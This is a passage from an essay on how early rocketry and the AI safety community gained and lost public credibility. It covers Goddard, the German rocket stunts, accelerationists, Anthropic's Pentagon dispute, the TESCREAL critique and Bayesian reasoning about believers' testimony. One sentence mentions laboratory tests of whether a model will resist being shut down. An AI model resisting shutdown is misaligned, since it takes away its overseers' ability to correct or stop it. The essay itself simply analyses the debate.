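Even someone who accepts both premises can reject the conclusion. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist, George, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it, so accepting would slow the research down. Williams thought this didn't settle whether George should take the job, because George is specially responsible for his own actions. Defenders of the AI companies can reply that AI, unlike nerve gas, may cure diseases as well as cause harm, so working on it is not wrong in itself. They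 can add that if only careful people refused the work for Williams's reason, it would be left to careless people. Von Braun could not have used this defence, since he never suggested that the V-2 was safer in his hands. He wanted the rocket to be built, whereas many people in AI safety say they would prefer that nobody built the most powerful systems yet.

### The cost of delay

Accelerationists think this debate wrongly treats waiting as safe. If AI could cure diseases and prevent accidents, every year of delay will lead to deaths that could have been avoided. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen calls such deaths "a form of murder". "Murder" is the wrong word, but he is right that failing to act can cause deaths. Regulators who keep an effective medicine off the market for a year also cause deaths, and these go unnoticed because the people who die had never heard of the drug.

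The strength of this argument depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. Extinction would kill everyone alive, roughly 8 billion people. Since 60 million is 0.75% of 8 billion, a year's delay would be worth it on this reckoning if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A smaller cut would be enough if AI saved fewer lives or if future generations count as well.

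Delaying AI without making it safer would cause deaths for no benefit, and accelerationists can fairly ask how the extra year would be used. People who think the risk of extinction is close to zero will also oppose delay if they weigh the deaths it would cause against the deaths it might prevent. So the two sides disagree mainly about how large the risk is and whether more time would reduce it, and much less about whether delay would harm people.

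### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The claim that careful developers do more good by leading the field assumes that they keep some control over what they build. Anthropic's dispute with the American military tested that assumption. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

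Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

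The government's concern is reasonable. A military can't easily depend on a supplier that might change how a system behaves, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how to defend the country. But a careful developer is supposed to be worth having because it keeps influence over its models. If the ruling stands, American companies that want military work will have a reason to give up some of that influence.

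Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms because most of its income comes from private customers, much as Malina's shares later freed him from needing a salary. Von Braun's group had only one sponsor, and no court would have heard a complaint against that sponsor. Refusing dissociated Anthropic from the uses it objected to, but whether it prevents those uses depends on the Pentagon's other suppliers. If they accept the terms Anthropic turned down, the military will have lost little more than access to one company's model.

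## How rocketry and AI safety lost and gained public credibility

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because customers and officials already took the company seriously. Rocket researchers had no such standing between the world wars. Caltech's rocket group left the word "rocket" out of the title of its 1938 report to a committee advising the Air Corps. But newspapers, professors, investors and generals judged rocketry separately, and publicity that put off one audience sometimes won over another.

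### The 1920 editorial against Goddard

On 12 January 1920 the *Boston Herald* announced on its front page that Goddard's new rocket might hit the Moon. The Smithsonian had just issued a press release about his study, which he had expected only academics to read. A day later the *New York Times* ran an editorial called "A Severe Strain on Credulity". It argued that a rocket would stop gaining speed once it left the atmosphere, because it needed "to have something better than a vacuum against which to react", and added that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". Longer extracts in Astronautics Now's *Robert H. Goddard Story* show that the editorial also accused Jules Verne of a scientific slip, because travellers stuck in orbit around the Moon in one of his novels fire rockets to get free.

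Goddard and Verne were right. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust and doesn't need air. Suppose a 1,000-kilogram rocket at rest throws out one kilogram of gas at 2,000 metres per second. Momentum is mass times velocity, and the total has to stay at zero, so the rocket must move the other way at about 2 metres per second. Air actually makes an engine weaker, even before drag comes into it. The thrust is

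F = ṁv_e + (p_e − p_a)A_e

where ṁ is the mass of gas leaving each second, v_e is its speed, p_e is its pressure as it leaves the nozzle, p_a is the pressure of the surrounding air, and A_e is the area of the nozzle's opening. In a vacuum p_a is zero, so the thrust is greater. If the opening measures a tenth of a square metre, air at sea level takes away about 10,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car.

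Goddard had tested rockets in a vacuum in 1916. An album compiled by his wife, *The Goddard Rocket Researches*, includes a photograph of him with the circular vacuum tube he used to show that rockets work better without air. The study that the *Times* mocked described these experiments. Rear Admiral William Sims, who had commanded American naval forces in Europe during the First World War, wrote to correct the newspaper. Launius and Coopersmith quote his letter in *Goddard and the 1920s space craze*. Sims recalled that one of his teachers at the Naval Academy had hung a large water bottle on its side from the ceiling and pulled out the cork, and the bottle had recoiled several inches. He explained that a gun would kick in a vacuum too, and that a rocket's thrust was a continuous kick.

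The *Times* printed a correction on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. The newspaper wrote, "It is now definitely established that a rocket can function in a vacuum" (as reprinted in Popular Science's *New York Times to NASA*, 2009). The wording suggests that the question was still open in 1920, but it had already been settled by then.

This is now the most famous attack on early rocketry, but it was not typical of the coverage. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, most newspapers were intensely curious about the Moon rocket, and others drew cartoons of it. Goddard was already secretive in 1917, when he would say only that his rockets were for studying the upper atmosphere. Astronautics Now blames the attack for his secrecy, but the ridicule can at most have strengthened a habit he already had.

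Goddard's admirers also caused him trouble. Captain Claude Collins of the New York City Air Police volunteered to ride the rocket to Mars, and over the years more than a hundred people made similar offers. Goddard, who thought he needed between $50,000 and $100,000, told reporters he would make faster progress "if there was less volunteering and more real support". Film-makers and magazine writers took up his idea too. In a catalogue of more than 3,000 science-fiction stories, only about five space stories from before 1920 used rockets. In the decade after the first science-fiction magazine appeared in 1926, 169 magazine stories did. Oberth's book and the German rocket cars contributed to this fashion, which meant that by the 1930s many Americans knew the space rocket mainly from pulp fiction. When the Smithsonian published Goddard's report on his liquid-fuel rocket tests in 1936, the newspapers,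 which had wanted a Moon rocket, almost entirely ignored it.

### Oberth's thesis and the rocket cars

By Teitel's account, Oberth's examiners in 1922 found his dissertation astonishing but unsuitable for a degree in classical physics, and they thought spaceflight belonged in science fiction. They did not say his physics was wrong. No established department covered the subject, so nobody had the job of deciding whether he was right. According to Touchpaper's *Early Rocketry Part 5*, he had to pay to have his book printed. The first printing sold quickly and advance orders took up the second, although most buyers probably skipped the calculations and turned to the part about spaceships. In 1929 he won the first international prize for astronautics, founded by a French aircraft manufacturer and a French banker. Neither his readership nor the prize came from the physicists who had turned him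 down.

Max Valier tried to win over the public directly. He wanted to reach space in stages, using rocket aeroplanes, and he needed patrons. In 1928 he persuaded Fritz von Opel to fit one of his company's racing cars with solid-fuel rockets. On the first test, on 12 March, the car took 35 seconds to cover 500 feet, an average of about ten miles an hour. Von Opel laughed, but stopped when Valier set off one of his small rockets on its own and it rose more than 1,300 feet in about two seconds.

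On 23 May von Opel himself drove an improved car with 24 rockets at a Berlin racetrack, in front of crowds and newsreel cameras, and reached 143 miles an hour. Weeks earlier an American had driven a car with ordinary piston engines at nearly 208. According to a Smithsonian magazine article on von Opel, the rocket cars did nothing to advance rocket technology, because they used ordinary solid fuel. Valier went on to rocket-powered rail cars, one of which destroyed its track, and a glider that caught fire in the air, though its pilot landed safely.

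Many VfR members thought these shows were turning their science into a sideshow. Oberth had wanted to test liquid-fuel engines privately and step by step, and he and Valier fell out over this. Valier eventually left the society he had helped found. The members had reason to worry about their reputation among engineers, but the stunts probably helped them with the army. Karl Becker seems to have ordered his search for military uses of the liquid-fuel rocket after reading about the stunts. They also started a popular craze that drew in sixteen-year-old Wernher von Braun.

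Rudolf Nebel went further than Valier when he signed a contract with the city of Magdeburg in January 1933 to launch a man in a rocket that June for 25,000 marks. Franz Mengering, who was behind the scheme, believed that people live on the inside of a hollow sphere and that a rocket fired straight up would hit the other side. The city hoped the launch would attract tourists. When the VfR's president and vice-president found out, they accused Nebel of falsifying the society's accounts and bringing "scientific disgrace" on it, and expelled him. Several unemployed members worked on the rocket anyway because it paid. No one flew in it. The stunt gained the society no important new supporter, and by then von Braun was already working for the army.

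### From "interplanetary" to "rocket" and from "rocket" to "jet"

In January 1931, about 2,000 people came to the American Interplanetary Society's first big public meeting in New York, where it showed parts of the film *Frau im Mond*. But the society had only about 100 members, and although some professors received its bulletin, very few would openly support space travel. On 6 April 1934, the members voted to rename it the American Rocket Society because, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Space Clubs and Societies*, they thought the word "interplanetary" was putting people off. The society insisted that it had not given up on interplanetary travel, but from then on it said little about the idea and concentrated on engines.

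In October 1935 two leading figures in American aeronautics, Alexander Klemin and Lester Gardner, came to watch the society test its motors. A flying fragment broke a spectator's elbow, but both men joined the society anyway. Klemin had been reading its bulletin since before the name change, so his interest can't have started with the new name. Three years later a member named James Wyld tested a motor cooled by its own fuel. It gave 90 pounds of thrust for more than 13 seconds and was almost cool to the touch afterwards. Its exhaust velocity of about 2.1 km/s was more than twice that of the VfR motor certified in 1930.

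The group at Caltech found that even the word "rocket" was too disreputable. In August 1938 Frank Malina wrote a report for the Consolidated Aircraft Company on "the rocket motor", and in early December he gave a talk at Caltech called "Facts and Fancies of Rockets". Von Kármán then sent him to Washington to brief the National Academy of Sciences committee advising the Air Corps. The paper he presented there on 28 December was called "Report on Jet Propulsion". Malina later explained that "rocket" had such a bad name in "serious scientific circles" that he and von Kármán thought it wise to copy the Air Corps, which had already dropped the word.

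Jerome Hunsaker, head of aeronautical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took on the committee's problem of icy windscreens and told von Kármán he could have the "Buck Rogers" job, a reference to the spaceman of a popular comic strip. In 1939 Malina's rocket research project became the Air Corps Jet Propulsion Research Project. The word "jet" was kept in the names of Aerojet, founded in 1942, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which took its name in 1944.

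"Jet propulsion" was an accurate description, since a rocket is one of several kinds of engine that push by expelling a jet of gas. The term doesn't seem to have misled anyone. When von Kármán requested $100,000 in 1939, Major Benjamin Chidlaw of the Air Corps asked whether he honestly thought the Corps should spend even $10,000 on "such a thing as rockets".

### What restored rocketry's reputation

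The American Rocket Society, by comparison, had a new name and a working motor but no powerful patron. In February 1934, two months before it changed its name, its former president G. Edward Pendray proposed a $100,000 fund for research on high-altitude rockets, but nothing came of it. He revived the plan in 1938, when he could point to Wyld's motor, and failed again. A few months later, the Caltech group asked for the same sum and got a tenth of it, though it did not yet have a motor that could help an aeroplane take off. Its advantages over Pendray were von Kármán, whom the Air Corps already trusted as an expert on aircraft, and a sponsor with a practical problem.

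General Arnold had asked for help with take-offs before Malina changed his vocabulary, so the military need came first. The new word probably made it less embarrassing for respected people to support the project, but they were paying for the prospect of shorter runways. Working motors mattered more afterwards. A naval officer watched the Ercoupe flights in August 1941 and urged the Navy to place a contract, which it did early in 1942.

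War increased both the need for rockets and the money to build them, and the V-2 removed any remaining doubt that large rockets worked. People could accept this without thinking any better of those who wanted to live on Mars. Money from a respected patron did not guarantee public attention. Charles Lindbergh, the most famous aviator in the world, persuaded the Guggenheims to support Goddard, but hardly any newspapers covered the results.

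### "Doomers", "cults" and effective altruists

AI safety has had respected supporters since at least 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, has led an international scientific report on AI safety. Critics find it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction when such people take it seriously, so many attack its supporters instead.

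"Doomer", a word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster, is used mostly by opponents, though some people have adopted it for themselves. In August 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, said that "doomer narratives" had been wrong. Marc Andreessen had written in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that concern about AI risk had "developed into a cult". Both men had made their careers investing in technology companies, which would lose money if governments took the warnings seriously. This financial interest is a reason to check their claims, as a safety researcher's salary is a reason to check the warnings. By contrast, Gebru and Torres, who coined the TESCREAL label, think the same community helps companies sell AI by exaggerating what it can do.

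Calling someone a "doomer" describes their mood or forecast without giving a reason to doubt the forecast, whereas calling a group a "cult" is a claim about how it treats its members. Outsiders can investigate that claim by asking whether members may disagree and leave, and what happens to those who do.

Former and current members are better placed than rival investors to answer this. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a University of Pennsylvania student feature from April 2026, interviewed several young people who had come through effective altruist programmes. One said the worksheets on a summer fellowship felt as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", but he later returned to teach on it and now works on AI safety. A former president of the University of Toronto's club found her mentors too eager to make converts, disliked feeling like a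 tool, and quit. Another woman avoided the community after instructors and students at a fellowship repeatedly challenged her feminism. She would speak only under a pseudonym because she had already faced a backlash for criticising the community and feared more. Her experience is more worrying than the worksheets, since freedom to criticise is one of the things that separate an intense community from a cult. A handful of interviews in one article can't show how common such experiences are.

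Effective altruism's reputation suffered most from how some of its members behaved. In 2023 *TIME* reported seven women's accounts of sexual harassment, coercion or assault in the movement, and that November a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, of fraud. Both cases gave people a reason to keep their distance from the movement, though neither bears on whether advanced AI is dangerous. Anthropic's early investors and staff included many people close to the movement, but in March 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term".

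Many people have dropped the effective altruism label while still working on AI risk. By 2024 the organisers of Penn's effective altruism club had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". One reason to drop the label is that a field needs allies who do not accept the whole philosophy. A person can want safer AI without caring about longtermism, just as Klemin could support better rocket motors without planning a trip to Mars.

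Some effective altruists think organisations lose too much by playing down the risk of extinction to win influence. They worry that these organisations will put off using that influence until it is too late, or will hire people who never shared the original aim. One complained of meeting several people who had finished an introductory AI safety course, apparently without learning that anyone feared extinction. By contrast, Brian Berkey, a Penn professor who has supported effective altruism since its early days, told 34th Street Magazine that the focus on AI would shrink the movement's appeal to "a narrow circle of people". Both may be right, because AI safety and effective altruism are trying to recruit different people.

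The American Rocket Society's experience partly supports the first worry. It said in 1934 that it had not abandoned interplanetary travel, then seldom mentioned it. Yet its work on engines was what spaceflight needed at the time. Whether AI safety can take the same course depends on whether work on the respectable problems, such as fraud or unreliable software, helps solve the catastrophic ones.

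### New names for funders and institutes

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said it had outgrown its role as adviser mainly to one couple and now worked with many donors. That is a good enough reason for a new name, and the organisation kept funding AI safety on a growing scale, so the change is only weak evidence that it was hiding from its past.

We can learn more about politics from governments' changes of name. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and called it the "AI Safety Summit". France called its 2025 meeting the "AI Action Summit". There, on 11 February, Vice-President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats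 such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

So "safety" had become unpopular with these governments partly because they associated it with rules about speech, which had little to do with extinction. The British change affected people who feared catastrophe less than those who studied bias, because testing whether models could help with biological weapons remained on the institute's agenda. Caltech's engineers also kept working on their motors when they gave up the word "rocket", although they then spent years on the Air Corps' problem. One can judge a renamed institute by whether its staff still test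 the same dangers and can still publish bad results.

### The accelerationists' reputation

Accelerationists use religious language at least as freely as the people they call a cult. An early statement of effective accelerationism's principles, from 2022, says the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe". Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes the pseudonymous account Beff Jezos and Filippo Marinetti, the Italian poet who founded Futurism and later helped write the Fascist manifesto of 1919. Marinetti's inclusion gave critics an easy target. Some of the religious language was a joke. But if shared slogans and revered founders make AI safety a cult, they make accelerationism one too, and they aren't evidence about what AI will do in either case.

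The movement's reputation has also depended more on its patrons than on its arguments. Verdon ran the Beff Jezos account anonymously until *Forbes* named him in December 2023. The account looked more serious once people knew that a physicist with a start-up ran it, much as von Kármán's support had helped the students at Caltech. By 2025 senior American officials were making similar arguments against restraint, though they had many other reasons to, including competition with China and the wishes of large companies.

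Accelerationists can also point to products that people use every day. These products are good evidence that AI is useful, but they do not show that restraint is unnecessary, just as the Ercoupe's flight did not show that people should settle other planets. The accelerationists' forecast of general abundance is as untested as the forecast of extinction.

### Public opinion and the November 2026 lawsuit

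The American public's views are closer to those of people who worry about AI. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published poll results in October 2026 titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. People can hold that view and still use AI. In the same poll, 21% of adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or issue in the midterm elections.

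This concern probably doesn't depend much on trust in effective altruists or rationalists, because most people have hardly heard of them. In a 2022 Rethink Priorities survey, taken before Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, fewer than one in ten American adults said they had come across the term "effective altruism". People may also think AI is moving too fast because they fear for their jobs or their children's schooling, so the AP-NORC result does not show that most Americans expect a catastrophe.

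The communities could still have influenced people who don't know their names. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed at about half for the next two years. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the rise may reflect people's first experience of a capable chatbot. But public warnings may also have contributed. In March 2023 a group with links to effective altruism organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The dates fit both explanations. A researcher could help separate them by showing people the same warning attributed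 to different sources, such as an effective altruist group, a company and a university, and measuring how much each version changed their minds.

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

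The plaintiffs therefore don't need a judge to trust effective altruists or rationalists. A manufacturer's warning is usually more credible, because companies rarely gain by calling their products dangerous. AI companies may be an exception. Sacks has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it, and a product that might threaten humanity also sounds very powerful to investors. The statements show what the leaders were willing to say in public, but the court would still need evidence about the models.

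### What a test can show

Rocket enthusiasts could answer sceptics with equipment that anyone could inspect. Sims refuted the *Times* with just a bottle and a cork, and a test could show whether Wyld's motor produced 90 pounds of thrust. If a motor failed, the engineers could build another. But nobody can fully demonstrate an AI catastrophe without causing it. Researchers can test parts of the forecast in a laboratory, such as whether a model will resist being shut down, but they then have to argue that a more powerful system would behave the same way outside the laboratory and do serious harm.

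A bad reputation is harder for AI safety to repair than it was for rocketry. Once rockets flew in space, Goddard's critics could see that they had been wrong. But if people heed a warning about AI and no disaster follows, the result looks the same as if there had been no danger. People who gave a correct warning may lose credibility because it worked, while people who were mistaken can claim that their warnings prevented a disaster.

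## What a community's origins show about whether its claims are true

Nobody can yet test the largest forecasts about AI, so people often judge them by who makes them and where the ideas behind them came from. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their paper on it in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

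### The TESCREAL argument

The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically change the human body and mind. The Extropians, who gathered around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s, were the first organised transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect a self-improving machine to far surpass human intelligence. Modern Cosmists, of whom the AI researcher Ben Goertzel is the best known, hope to settle and re-engineer space.

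Gebru and Torres relied on the movements' own writings, on journalists' reports about their funding, and on histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. As summarised by Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, their argument has four main premises:

1. The same people and ideas run through all seven movements.
2. The movements descend from early eugenics by way of transhumanism, and still share its prejudices.
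3. Their beliefs drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do more or less any intellectual task.
4. That race harms people now, especially people whom society already treats badly.

Gebru and Torres conclude that trying to build an "everything system" is inherently unsafe and urge researchers to build systems with a definite purpose. They call the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", because companies use both to justify building AGI.

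### Whether the seven movements are one

There is good evidence that these movements share members. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion with Gebru, Torres gives Nick Bostrom as an example. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, is close to Goertzel and helped found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres says the acronym TESCREAL began as shorthand, because listing so many affiliations after each name made the paper unmanageable.

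Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with links to effective altruism, that sharing people and assumptions doesn't make the movements a single ideology. Gebru and Torres put Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen in the same bundle, but Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths. Both men assume that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree about elections and the rule of law. A medieval peasant would need to know about that agreement to understand American politics, but could not use it to predict how anyone would vote. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist, and many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

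Torres replies in RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) that the bundle is a secular religion large enough to contain a "clash of eschatologies" (rival doctrines about how the world will end), and compares its quarrels to family disputes. Religions do contain such quarrels, so disagreement alone does not refute the idea of a bundle. But if the bundle includes both people who would stop AI and people who would speed it up, we can infer little from someone's membership about what they will do, and nothing about which side is right.

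### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to change populations over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Supporters of the second wave, which emerged in the 1990s, hope to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technologies. They call their version liberal because individuals would choose it, but Torres doubts that it would stay voluntary.

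The biologist Julian Huxley connects transhumanism with the first wave. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. But the nonprofit Globaïa's summary of the paper dates the transhumanist movement itself to the late 1980s. The shared word is not enough to show that the movement descends from Huxley; a historian would also need evidence that its founders learned from him or from people he had influenced.

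Philosophers grouped Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky together as Cosmists, although Siddiqi found little evidence that one had taught the other. Torres traces modern Cosmism back to these Russians but stresses that the paper is mainly about Goertzel's version. Even if Goertzel took the name from them, that would show only that he liked their ideas, and he could have become interested in AI for other reasons. People who fear death and have read some astronomy can arrive at similar hopes on their own.

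Each link in a line of descent therefore needs its own evidence, such as a citation, a letter or a record of two people working together. Bostrom's ties to the Extropians and the longtermists have such evidence, and so does Huxley's tie to eugenics. The link from Huxley to the Extropians needs more, and a line from Fedorov to today's AI companies would need much more.

Proving that an idea descends from eugenics might still not discredit it. *Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, 2026) points out that eugenics in the early twentieth century was an ordinary application of science rather than a perversion of it. Too much of modern thought is therefore connected with eugenics for the connection to discredit any one part. For example, Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, all eugenicists, developed many of the basic methods of statistics, which researchers now use to find racial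 bias in algorithms.

Besides tracing the movements' ancestry, Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices survive in these communities, citing a preoccupation with IQ and longtermists who approvingly cite Charles Murray, a political scientist who has suggested that genes partly explain racial gaps in test scores. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, attributes such prejudices to the movements' eugenic roots. The charge of prejudice is serious whether or not the movements have any connection with Galton, but the evidence is mostly a collection of examples. Torres said of discriminatory ideas that "once you start looking for them, they show up everywhere", which could be true of many large groups. To show that these communities are unusually prejudiced, someone would have to compare them with similar people elsewhere in universities and technology companies.

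*Whose Safety?* measures the neglect of racism in AI safety research and attributes it to eugenic roots. Of the 2,182 safety papers it identified, only eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. But a language model assigned each paper to one field, using definitions that placed discrimination under AI ethics, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would not have counted as a safety paper. The result still shows how seldom safety researchers mention race even in passing. Eugenic roots could explain that, but so could ordinary specialisation.

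### Influence on AGI and the resulting harm

Gebru connects the bundle to the leading AI companies through people and funding. She places DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg within it and notes that Elon Musk and Peter Thiel were early funders of DeepMind. Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not share these beliefs and may not know how close they are to the bundle.

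The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", but did not address the missing strands. One of them is older than the organised transhumanist movement. In a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop, the scientists who named artificial intelligence hoped that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. So the wish for a general machine did not begin with the Extropians, though they and their successors may have helped revive it.

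The paper's argument about harm is its strongest part, and it does not depend on eugenics. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application but cannot properly test an undefined one like AGI. They are right that no set of tests could cover everything people might do with such a system, and many AI safety researchers share this worry. A general system could still be safe enough to use, since people also rely on computers and electricity for purposes nobody listed in advance, but the limits of testing put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who says it is safe.

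Gebru also describes Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output. One said that after five months of this work, he had lost his family because of his mental state. Such harm matters whatever the company believed, but it is poor evidence that ideology was responsible, because a company with purely commercial motives could have hired the same workers on the same terms.

Torres also fears that people who expect a utopia will think almost anything is justified in reaching it. Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting that way. Most of the conduct Torres criticises, such as raising funds and advising people on how to talk to journalists, is common to every movement. Bankman-Fried's fraud is the obvious exception. Brennan answers that effective altruists universally condemned it, but condemning a crime afterwards does not show that the movement's ideas played no part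 in it. Brennan thinks the two sides mainly disagree about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than about the climate depends on whether they expect AI to cause human extinction within thirty years.

### The genetic fallacy and its limit

Some critics infer from the ideologies associated with AI alignment research that it lacks "moral and intellectual legitimacy", according to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023). If they mean that its predictions are false because of where they came from, they are committing the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a claim's origin as proof that it is true or false. Tsiolkovsky wanted the "lowest races" to die out, but his rocket equation is still correct. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of later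 experiments.

Critics of the TESCREAL argument can make the same mistake. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, traces Gebru and Torres's own language to twentieth-century debates about determinism and a Christian doctrine of the end times. That may be where it comes from, but this would not weaken Gebru and Torres's point about testing undefined systems.

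Studying a community's origins may still reveal whom it has left out. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) report in *Studying People to Study AI* that scholars criticised AI safety's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism for excluding outsiders, and that the field broadened in response. That criticism could be fair even if all the insiders' predictions were true.

A community's origins also affect how much anyone should rely on a believer's word. If a person would have believed something whether or not it was true, their belief is hardly evidence for it. We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how weak that evidence is.

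### How much a believer's word is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate about AI. Suppose that someone gives a claim C a 20% chance of being true, and then hears a devoted believer assert it. Call the assertion E. The new probability is

P(C|E) = P(E|C)P(C) / [P(E|C)P(C) + P(E|not C)P(not C)]

where P(E|C) is how likely the believer would be to assert the claim if it were true, and P(E|not C) is how likely they would be to assert it if it were false. Suppose these are 95% and 85%. The calculation is then

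0.95 × 0.20 / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.87 ≈ 22%

The believer's word has raised the probability by only two points. Now replace the believer with a test that gives a positive result 90% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false:

0.90 × 0.20 / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 53%

The test is better evidence than the believer because it seldom gives a positive result when the claim is false, even though the believer is more likely to say yes when the claim is true. The strength of the evidence depends on the rate of positive answers when the claim is true divided by the rate when it is false, which is about 1.1 for the believer and 4.5 for the test.

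The believer's word never lowers the probability below the starting figure of 20%, however devoted the believer is. Learning that someone is a devotee is a reason to stop relying on their word and return to roughly that figure. Treating their devotion as a reason to think the claim is false is the genetic fallacy.

More believers add less evidence than one might expect. The combined testimony of ten who had made up their minds independently would raise the probability to about 43%, but if all ten had read the same essays and learned from each other, their testimony would count for little more than one person's.

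A believer's change of sides is much better evidence. On the same figures, a devotee would deny the claim 5% of the time if it were true and 15% of the time if it were false, so a denial would cut the probability that it is true from 20% to about 8%. Torres did leave longtermism, but for reasons that have little to do with whether AI is dangerous. In the Truthdig discussion, Torres cites reading scholars who were not white men, finding the arguments in population ethics weaker than expected, and learning how some utopian movements had turned violent. These are reasons to doubt that the longtermists' future is worth pursuing. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

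People who resisted a claim for years before accepting it also deserve more weight than people who joined its community early. Torres remembers struggling to interest researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in superintelligence. Gebru, who knew Bengio, says he was not part of the bundle before he became alarmed. She finds his change of mind baffling and wonders whether scientists adopt such beliefs to feel important. If that is why he changed his mind, his warning deserves less weight. But he had a reputation to lose and no early attachment to the idea, so he was probably less likely than a lifelong believer to accept it regardless of the evidence.

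The same reasoning applies to accelerationists. An investor who owns shares in AI companies would probably predict abundance whether or not it was coming. In all these cases, the hard part is estimating how often someone would make a claim if it were false. The best guide is what they and people like them said about earlier questions that have since been answered.

### Visionary movements with weaker records

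Judging by earlier movements is risky because people remember the ones that succeeded. Historians study Tsiolkovsky and Goddard because rockets worked. Anyone who knew only their stories might conclude that experts usually laugh at visionaries who turn out to be right. Hardly anyone has heard of Franz Mengering, another visionary rocket enthusiast, who hoped a rocket would confirm that people live inside a hollow sphere.

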